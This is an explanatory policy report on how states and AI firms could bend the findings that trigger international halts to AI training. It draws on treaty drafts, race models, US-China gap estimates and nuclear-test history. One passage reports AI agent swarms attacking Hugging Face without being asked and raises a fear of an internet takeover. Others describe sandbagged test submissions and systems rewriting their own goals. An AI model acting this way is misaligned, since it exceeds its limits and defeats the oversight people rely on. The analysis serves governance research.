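# How states and firms can manipulate decisions to halt AI training when models become dangerous

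## What a capability-triggered halt is and where the decision can be bent

A capability-triggered halt is a mandatory stop or slowdown of AI training that takes effect once an official body finds that a model has reached an agreed level of dangerous ability. That level is the capability trigger, and the body's decision on whether a model has reached it is the finding. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements with such a halt because they worry that advanced AI could help people build weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. The halt depends on the finding, and the states and companies with the most at stake own the models, hold most of the information about them and would have a say in who judges them.

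### Models, training runs and triggers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A developer makes one by running huge quantities of data through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of parameters. One such process of adjustment is called a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the term broadly to include both pre-training, the first long pass over general data, and the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model.

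Developers don't program a frontier model's abilities directly and cannot reliably forecast which ones a training run will produce, so they have to test for them. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as break into computer systems, deceive people, help someone acquire weapons or copy itself onto new machines. Testing methods are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly. It also notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

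Even an unmanipulated test score is hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide a novice through making a bioweapon. Righetti would like tests direct enough to persuade policymakers on their own, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help.

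Computing power is far easier to measure. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step, and a compute threshold is a limit on how many of these a training run may use, or may use without oversight. More computation tends to yield more capable models, and the chips that do the work are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them. (Where to put the number is another matter: the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.)

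A fixed compute cap forbids training runs above a certain size, whatever the resulting model can do, so inspectors can apply it before a run begins. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, so someone has to test a trained or partly trained model and judge the result. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but they settled for compute because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), used compute for much the same reason.

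A fixed cap on training computation, used as a substitute for a capability trigger, becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained right at the cap would match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. A capability trigger doesn't have this problem, but it comes late. By the time assessors find a dangerous ability, somebody already has the dangerous model. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control its use as well as further training, which takes more invasive measures.

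A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a qualitative term like "dangerous ability". Scher and colleagues illustrate this advantage of quantitative limits with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### Two draft agreements

The MIRI draft is mostly a compute cap, but it also includes a capability trigger. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves those below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. For anything in between, a state must report the run in advance, provide access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, may monitor the run and request copies of the model during training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it deems the run safe to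 continue. The draft's list of twenty definitions does not include "worrisome".

The order can cover a single training run or a whole class of runs. Stopping one run amounts to an individual halt, which binds each party only when its own model crosses the trigger. Stopping a class of runs could also bind parties whose models had shown nothing alarming. If the class is wide enough, the order becomes a general halt, which binds every party as soon as any one party's model crosses the trigger.

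An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, oversees the agency. The council appoints and can recall the agency's head, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. Read literally, this lets either country veto an order to pause its own training run. Either could also keep the other's mid-sized runs from starting by having its inspector decline to sign. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because they think no agreement is viable without both. They offer the text as an illustration, call many of its numbers guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

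Scholefield and colleagues propose a lighter measure, called a conditional AI safety treaty. Crossing its compute threshold would trigger an audit of the model, the developer's information security and its corporate governance, rather than ending the project. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks looked unacceptable.

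The conditional treaty uses compute as an "initial filter", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work on thresholds, and the audit that follows decides whether training stops. The treaty therefore depends more on the audit than the MIRI draft does. The MIRI draft's ban on the largest runs would still stand if someone corrupted its agency's monitoring, whereas a corrupted audit under the conditional treaty could let a run of any size through. It also matters which countries the institutes belong to. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, they listed such bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China.

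### From wording to consequence

Suppose a treaty sets its trigger at the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Country A has the best models and country B is a year behind. The decision has to pass through six steps before anyone's training stops, and each step gives a party a chance to influence the outcome.

1. Negotiators word the trigger. A party can press for wording that its rival's models will meet before its own do.
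2. Parties declare their models and training runs, or accuse a rival of having crossed the line. A party can leave its strongest model out of the declaration, or make an accusation that it knows to be thin.
3. Assessors test the models. A party can hand over a weakened version, or one that it has coached for the tests.
4. A panel weighs the evidence. A party can get sympathetic experts onto the panel, or lean on the experts already there.
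5. Members vote on a finding. A party can stall, bargain for votes or use a veto.
6. Authorities apply the consequence. A party can comply slowly, or claim that its most important run falls under an exemption.

The testing link is weaker than it may look. Scher and Thiergart list three main difficulties when one country evaluates another's model. The testers must be sure they have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must work.

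A decision like this can produce a wrongful halt, which stops training when no model has crossed the trigger, or a missed halt, which lets training go on when one has. In the example, A would probably fear the wrongful halt more and B the missed one. A missed halt is easier to engineer if the treaty requires a positive finding before anything stops, because a party that wants to avoid a halt needs to succeed at only one step, by hiding the model, spoiling the test, or blocking the vote. A party that wants to force an undeserved halt on a rival has to get a false claim past the testers, then the panel, then the vote, unless it got loose wording into the trigger at the start.

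That imbalance depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to supply evidence of safety. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, unclear evidence stops a training run rather than letting it continue, so it becomes easy to halt a rival's run by undermining its proof of safety.

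### Disagreement, politicization and manipulation

A dispute over a finding does not show that anyone is cheating. If a model scores high on a virology exam, an expert who thinks like Righetti may say the exam proves little about real weapons, while one who thinks like Miotti and Wasil may say training should stop because the developer has not shown the model to be safe. Neither needs a stake in the outcome to reach that view. With tests as immature as these, such honest disagreement would be common.

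Politicization occurs when a party's interests, rather than the evidence, shape a finding that is supposed to be technical. It need not be deliberate. An official in country A can interpret an ambiguous score in the way that suits A and sincerely believe that interpretation. Strategic manipulation is a deliberate attempt to move the finding in the actor's favor, such as submitting a model that engineers have secretly made worse at biology.

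One way to tell whether a party's disagreement is honest is to ask whether it would hold the same view if its position and its rival's were reversed. Suppose B demands a halt because A's model reached a certain score. If B would also accept a halt on its own model at that score, with A a year behind, B is disagreeing honestly, even if it is wrong. If it would not, its interest explains at least part of its view.

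It is hard to tell whether someone would make the same argument if they and their rival swapped positions, mainly because nobody can observe that situation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an argument by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Evidence about the attacks could settle part of that claim, but no evidence can establish what Bessent would say about the value of a lead if China held it. The same doubt applies to AI companies that call for a slowdown while running leading laboratories.

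A party's position also affects what it knows. A model's developer has seen it fail in ways that outsiders have not, so a leading developer may be calm about its own model because it is better informed, because it is self-interested, or both. Swapping who owns a model can also change facts that should affect the decision to halt. A model is more dangerous when its owner guards it badly, so a state could have a good reason to treat two equally capable models differently.

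The swap test also cannot distinguish politicization from manipulation, because both fail it. Telling them apart takes evidence of intent, such as internal messages, or proof that the model tested differed from the model in use. Outsiders can look for real cases that come close to a swap. For example, they can compare a party's statements from when it was behind with those it made after it took the lead, or look at how a government judged its own country's model and a foreign one on the same test. Neither comparison is clean, because the technology will usually have changed in between, but if a party changes its standard every time its ranking changes, that is fairly good evidence that the standard depends on the ranking.

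### Evidence and negotiations so far

No international halt of this kind has ever operated, so the evidence on how parties would manipulate one comes from related areas. Formal models work out what a self-interested party would do, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. Arms control and other treaties provide a record of what states did when the stakes were high, though these agreements usually covered things like warheads and factories, which are easier to count than abilities. Field experiments on auditors can show cause and effect, but they come from other industries. The conduct of AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026 is the closest in subject, but the rules in that period were mostly voluntary, and a bad test result did not automatically stop a training run. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, not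 that it will achieve its purpose with AI.

In late 2026, the United States and China are still some way from agreeing on a trigger for halting AI training. The two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. A summit in Washington later that month set up a channel for reporting incidents and a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

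When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to remarks Bessent made to CNBC that AsiaOne carried. They disagreed on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

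The White House Accord of September 29 is a voluntary promise signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Britain wants governments to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which has four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that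 AI is a force for good. The guardrails do not specify what ability in a model would oblige anyone to stop training. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

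## Who gains from an early halt and who gains from a late one

To manipulate a finding to its advantage, a party has to know which finding would help it. That depends on whether it is ahead of its rivals, how fast the gap is changing, and whether the halt applies to all parties or only one.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose assessors can score every model on a single scale of dangerous capability. The leader's best model scores 100 and gains 4 points a month. The follower's scores 88 and gains 5. The gap starts at 12 points and shrinks by one a month, so without a halt the follower would catch up after a year, when both would score 148.

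Under a general halt, the leader and the follower both stop on the day that either one reaches the trigger. A trigger at 104 stops them after one month, with the leader 11 points ahead, while a trigger at 140 stops them after ten months, with the leader only 2 points ahead. Under an individual halt at 112, the leader stops at month 3, when the follower is at 103. The follower keeps training and closes the 9-point gap in another 1.8 months, before month 5.

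| Trigger | Leader reaches it | Gap left by a general halt | Follower draws level under an individual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Month 1 | 11 points | Month 3.2 |
| 112 | Month 3 | 9 points | Month 4.8 |
| 140 | Month 10 | 2 points | Month 10.4 |

So a trigger at 112 favors the leader if the halt is general, because it preserves three quarters of the leader's advantage. If the halt is individual, the trigger favors the leader's rivals, because the leader loses its whole advantage within two months.

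The parties' preferences about timing also reverse. Under a general halt, the leader wants a low trigger and the follower wants a high one, ideally above 148. At 160, the follower would reach the trigger first, with the leader 2.4 points behind. Under an individual halt, the leader wants a high trigger, because its lead lasts more than ten months at 140 but less than five at 112. For the leader, an individual halt is much like slowing down alone, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

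A general halt preserves the gap between the leader and its rivals for as long as it lasts, so a leader that values its lead has a reason to prolong the halt. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) notes that some actors may spend resources on keeping limits in place after safe development has become possible. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting the limits, whether or not this serves the conditions' purpose.

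### A follower that is falling behind

If the follower gains 3 points a month instead of 5, the gap grows. A general halt then leaves the follower 13 points behind at a trigger of 104, 15 behind at 112 and 22 behind at 140. In this case the follower has a competitive reason to want an early general halt, and the leader would rather wait.

A leader in this position might not need its rival's agreement to slow down. The essay *America First* points out that the case for coordinating a slowdown with China rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States. In the example, the leader could slow from 4 points a month to 3 and keep its 12-point lead indefinitely. If it stopped completely at 112, though, the follower would draw level five months later.

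All of this assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A follower that makes much of its progress by copying would slow down once the leader stopped, so the leader would lose less by halting alone.

### When shared danger outweighs advantage

So far the parties care only about who is ahead. Now suppose that more capable models carry a greater risk of a disaster that would harm both. If a general halt comes at 140 rather than 112, the follower ends up 2 points behind instead of 9, but it also faces seven more months of rising danger.

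Let v be the value the follower puts on one point of relative position, D the cost to it of a disaster, and p the extra probability of disaster from letting the race run on to 140. The follower should prefer the earlier halt when pD is greater than 7v. If it considers a disaster as bad as falling another 100 points behind, the break-even risk is 7%. If it considers a disaster ten times worse than that, the break-even risk is 0.7%. (The calculation leaves out whatever good the more capable models would do.)

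An early general halt protects both the leader's safety and its lead, so a leading company or state's support for one is weak evidence that it thinks the models are dangerous. A follower that is catching up would lose a chance to close the gap, so its support for an early general halt is better evidence. Under an individual halt, an early trigger sets the leader back more than the follower, so the leader's support is the better evidence.

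### What formal models of races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

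When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it, where s is its safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams and the same µ and e, 80% do. With two teams and half the enmity, none do.

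Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team race with e = 1, their formulas give a 67% risk of disaster whether teams know only their own capability or each other's as well. With e = 0.5, the risk is zero when teams know nothing, 56% when they know only their own capability, and 42% when they also know each other's. This matters for halts because assessors who publish test scores show each rival where it stands.

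When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the leader takes the most risk when a rival is close behind. By that logic, if the leader halted alone and a rival caught up, a reckless race would follow when the halt ended. A halt by every team that preserved a wide lead would leave the leader more room to be careful.

That conclusion doesn't always hold. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. In their model, two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 that may rise over time. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than deploying one level below, except at level 3, where the technology is safe.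 A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is less than 1.

Stafford and colleagues compared a tie at level 2 with a gap, where one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's weaker technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it at once. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because with more knowledge it can get the same performance more safely. They proved this for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and found numerical evidence that it holds more widely.

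The payoffs in this model also give a rough measure of how much risk a desperate state would accept. A state that is certain to lose if it waits gets −e by waiting. If it takes a gamble that causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise wins, it gets −p on average, so it should gamble whenever p is less than e. At an enmity (e) of 0.3, it would accept up to a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

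In the leader-follower example, a general halt at 112 leaves the follower 9 points behind, perhaps for years. If enmity is high and the follower's models are already useful, it may deploy them or cheat. The halt at 112 suits the leader best, but it could then be the more dangerous outcome for both.

A halt meant to buy time for safety research could also backfire if the research only half succeeds, because a modest safety improvement can tempt states into risks they would otherwise have avoided. In one calculation by Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, neither of two unequal states deployed when the most powerful version it knew how to build carried more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both deployed their most powerful version.

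Neither race model includes a halt or an assessor, so both bear on the question only indirectly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) is more relevant because it models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range. A similar exchange might persuade the follower in the example to accept a trigger at 112, if it valued what it received at more than the 7 points it lost by not waiting for 140.

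Finke directly discusses an agreement between unequal rivals but does not model it mathematically. Finke expects signatories' incentives to "depend sensitively" on how far the leading state is ahead of the next, and assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Recent measurements of this lead range from roughly half that to slightly more.

### How far apart the United States and China are

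Most current estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, this comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap in the example is almost the same, since a leader gaining 4 points a month would have passed the follower's score of 88 three months ago.

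Other measures show a wider gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry measures the lag in cybersecurity skills, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated in April that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

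With a seven-month lag, the follower in the example would start at 72 instead of 88. A general halt would then leave it 25 points behind if called at 112, and still 18 behind if called at 140. Under an individual halt at 112, the follower would need five months to catch up after the leader stopped, instead of less than two. A leader therefore gains more from a general halt when the real gap is wider, and keeps its lead longer under an individual one.

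Who wants an early halt depends on whether China is catching up, which is less clear. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights were released, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, so it looks as if China is catching up. The distribution of computing power suggests the opposite. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

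The gap also grows between the follower's releases and shrinks when a new one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month only because Moonshot released nothing better. A general halt just before the follower's next release would preserve a wider gap than one just after it, so a few weeks' delay in the finding that triggers the halt could help the follower a lot.

### Secret models and doubt about who leads

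These figures cover only public models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose the leader in the example has a secret model 8 points better than its public one. If assessors apply a trigger of 112 to public models, the general halt still comes at month 3, but the leader then has a model at 120, and its true lead is 17 points rather than 9.

The leader would probably keep that model, too. Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, since the parameters of a top open-weight model take up only about a terabyte. A model that needed 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. If it can also do AI research, it could keep improving its owner's methods during the halt, and the gap would grow.

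The parties may not agree on who is ahead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the lead changing hands several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the Chinese model scored 55 at launch on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only one American model, at 58, and ahead of three others, at 53.

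The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

Uncertainty about who leads can make agreement easier. If each party thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind by the same margin when a general halt comes, its expected advantage is zero wherever the trigger is set, so the parties have only the shared danger to consider when setting it. But if both are confident that they are behind and catching up, both have a competitive reason to hold out for a late halt.

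## Why a leading state or firm may call for an early halt

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry to slow down, and Chinese officials replied that Americans were trying to protect their lead. Nobody was negotiating a halt triggered by model capabilities, but the dispute shows how hard it is to interpret a warning from a party that would gain if others heeded it.

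### The proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

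The plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

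Amodei also wanted to keep China's access to chips restricted. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the request in Amodei's essay that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and his call to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

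The leader-follower example shows how these two requests fit together. A leader that is 12 points ahead of a follower gaining 5 points a month can stop for 2.4 months before the follower catches up. If chip controls slow the follower to 3 points a month, the leader can stop for four months. A leader would want the controls whether it cared only about safety, because they allow a longer pause, or only about winning, because they slow the follower.

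*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and again urges Washington to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The sequel also proposes something close to a capability trigger. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under American law, this would be an individual halt, binding American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei's conditions for a full pause are stricter. He said on December 6 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause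 AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026). He rated the chances of that "very low" but thought it worth trying.

### China's answer

Beijing replied two days after the September essay. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". According to Stan, the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI.

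The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published a series of interviews with experts who took the same view. The technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. The leader-follower example likewise predicts that a leader will want a general halt when its lead is shrinking. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages.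 The newspaper's editors chose whom to interview, so these quotations are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think.

Senior Chinese advisers gave a more detailed answer at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount," according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

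The advisers did not reject every limit. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which seems close to a capability trigger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. China might agree more readily to a halt tied to a specific dangerous ability than to a general slowdown.

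China's refusal also serves its interests if it is catching up, because market forces would let Chinese companies keep closing the gap. In 2023, some mainland and Hong Kong experts supported an open letter calling for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. But these experts were different people from the advisers in Hong Kong, so the contrast is weak evidence that anyone changed position as China caught up.

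Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If they are right, China would reject a proposal that froze the current ranking, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

### The leading state was not the one asking

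The American government opposed a slowdown, although the Chinese critics treated Amodei's essay as American policy. Two days after Amodei published it, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but insisted on staying ahead. Their opposition makes it less likely that the slowdown was a national plan to keep China in second place.

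Ma answered that both American positions come from the same protectionism, because officials want to keep racing to stay ahead and companies want to slow their rivals. That may be true of some people on each side. But if calls to slow down or speed up are both treated as containment, nothing Americans say about the pace of AI development could be evidence against the theory.

Anthropic's earlier statements give the Chinese critics better evidence. In May, four months before Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was publicly arguing for a bigger American lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) urged tighter chip controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic wrote that these measures might make it possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also expected safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large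 advantage.

In its May paper, Anthropic also gave a safety reason for wanting the lead. It argued that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since the leader in that model takes fewer risks when it is far ahead. A company that believed the argument would ask for the same things as one that only wanted to win.

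Swapping the two countries' positions does not settle the matter either. Amodei would presumably not ask the United States to accept a freeze if China were ahead. But his stated reason, that China's government is authoritarian and could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, would still apply if China led.

### Profiting from a rule that one also believes in

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf thinks that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, and that the company would revise its proposals if they ever hindered it. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

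Economists call the strategy that Karpf suspects "raising rivals' costs". Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts competitors more. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the leader's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals'. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises by $5 and the leader earns $3 more on every unit it still sells. In general, the leader profits when the price it can charge at its existing output rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a price war, the strategy does not require the leader to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

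Chip controls fit this description well, because they make computing power scarcer for Chinese companies and cost Anthropic little. Mandatory evaluators fit it less well. Anthropic has already agreed to host them, so a legal requirement would add more to its competitors' costs than to its own. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who run two of those competitors, both welcomed the essay, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected the rules to handicap them. A fixed cost does more harm to small companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and half from one that earns $100 million.

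The law is also an obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit their output can look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why sincere and selfish campaigners often support the same rule. When American states banned Sunday liquor sales, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while pleasing both groups. A single AI company can have both motives, since some of its researchers may fear a disaster while its shareholders would profit from weaker competition.

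The Baptists may have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers profited from the ban. But the two groups would disagree about the details of the law, because a Baptist would be glad to see the police shut down the bootleggers too. Similarly, a leader whose main concern is safety should be willing to consider a halt that reduces the danger just as much but preserves less of its lead.

### Nuclear tests in 1958 and field guns in 1899

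On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin its own series, Hardtack, in the Pacific. If the United States had accepted the offer, it would have given up the results of Hardtack while the Soviet Union kept the results of its tests. The Americans went ahead with 35 tests between April and August.

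Four days after the last of these, on August 22, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year starting October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. In the weeks before the deadline, the Americans squeezed in another 37 tests in Nevada. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing by then, carried out its last two tests in early November, after the talks had begun.

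Each government had offered to stop testing when a halt would do little harm to its own program and much more to its rival's. The offers may still have been sincere, because even a government that wants a ban will find it easier to propose one after finishing its own tests. The two countries kept to the moratorium for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Countries that were further behind had less reason to cooperate. France tested its first bomb in 1960, during the moratorium. In 1963 the leading powers agreed on a partial test ban. China denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve their monopoly, refused to sign, and tested its first bomb the following year.

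A country that is behind can also call for a freeze. In August 1898, Tsar Nicholas II invited other governments to a conference on limiting armaments, which met at The Hague the next year. Rival armies were acquiring quick-firing field guns, and Russia would have struggled to pay for its own. The Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, had first suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree to do without the new guns. At The Hague, Russia proposed that countries freeze their peacetime armies and military budgets for five years, not counting colonial troops.

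Germany's delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, objected that troop numbers were a poor measure of military strength, which also depends on things like railways. The conference rejected the freeze and agreed only that limits on military spending would be desirable. Russia later adopted its own quick-firing guns.

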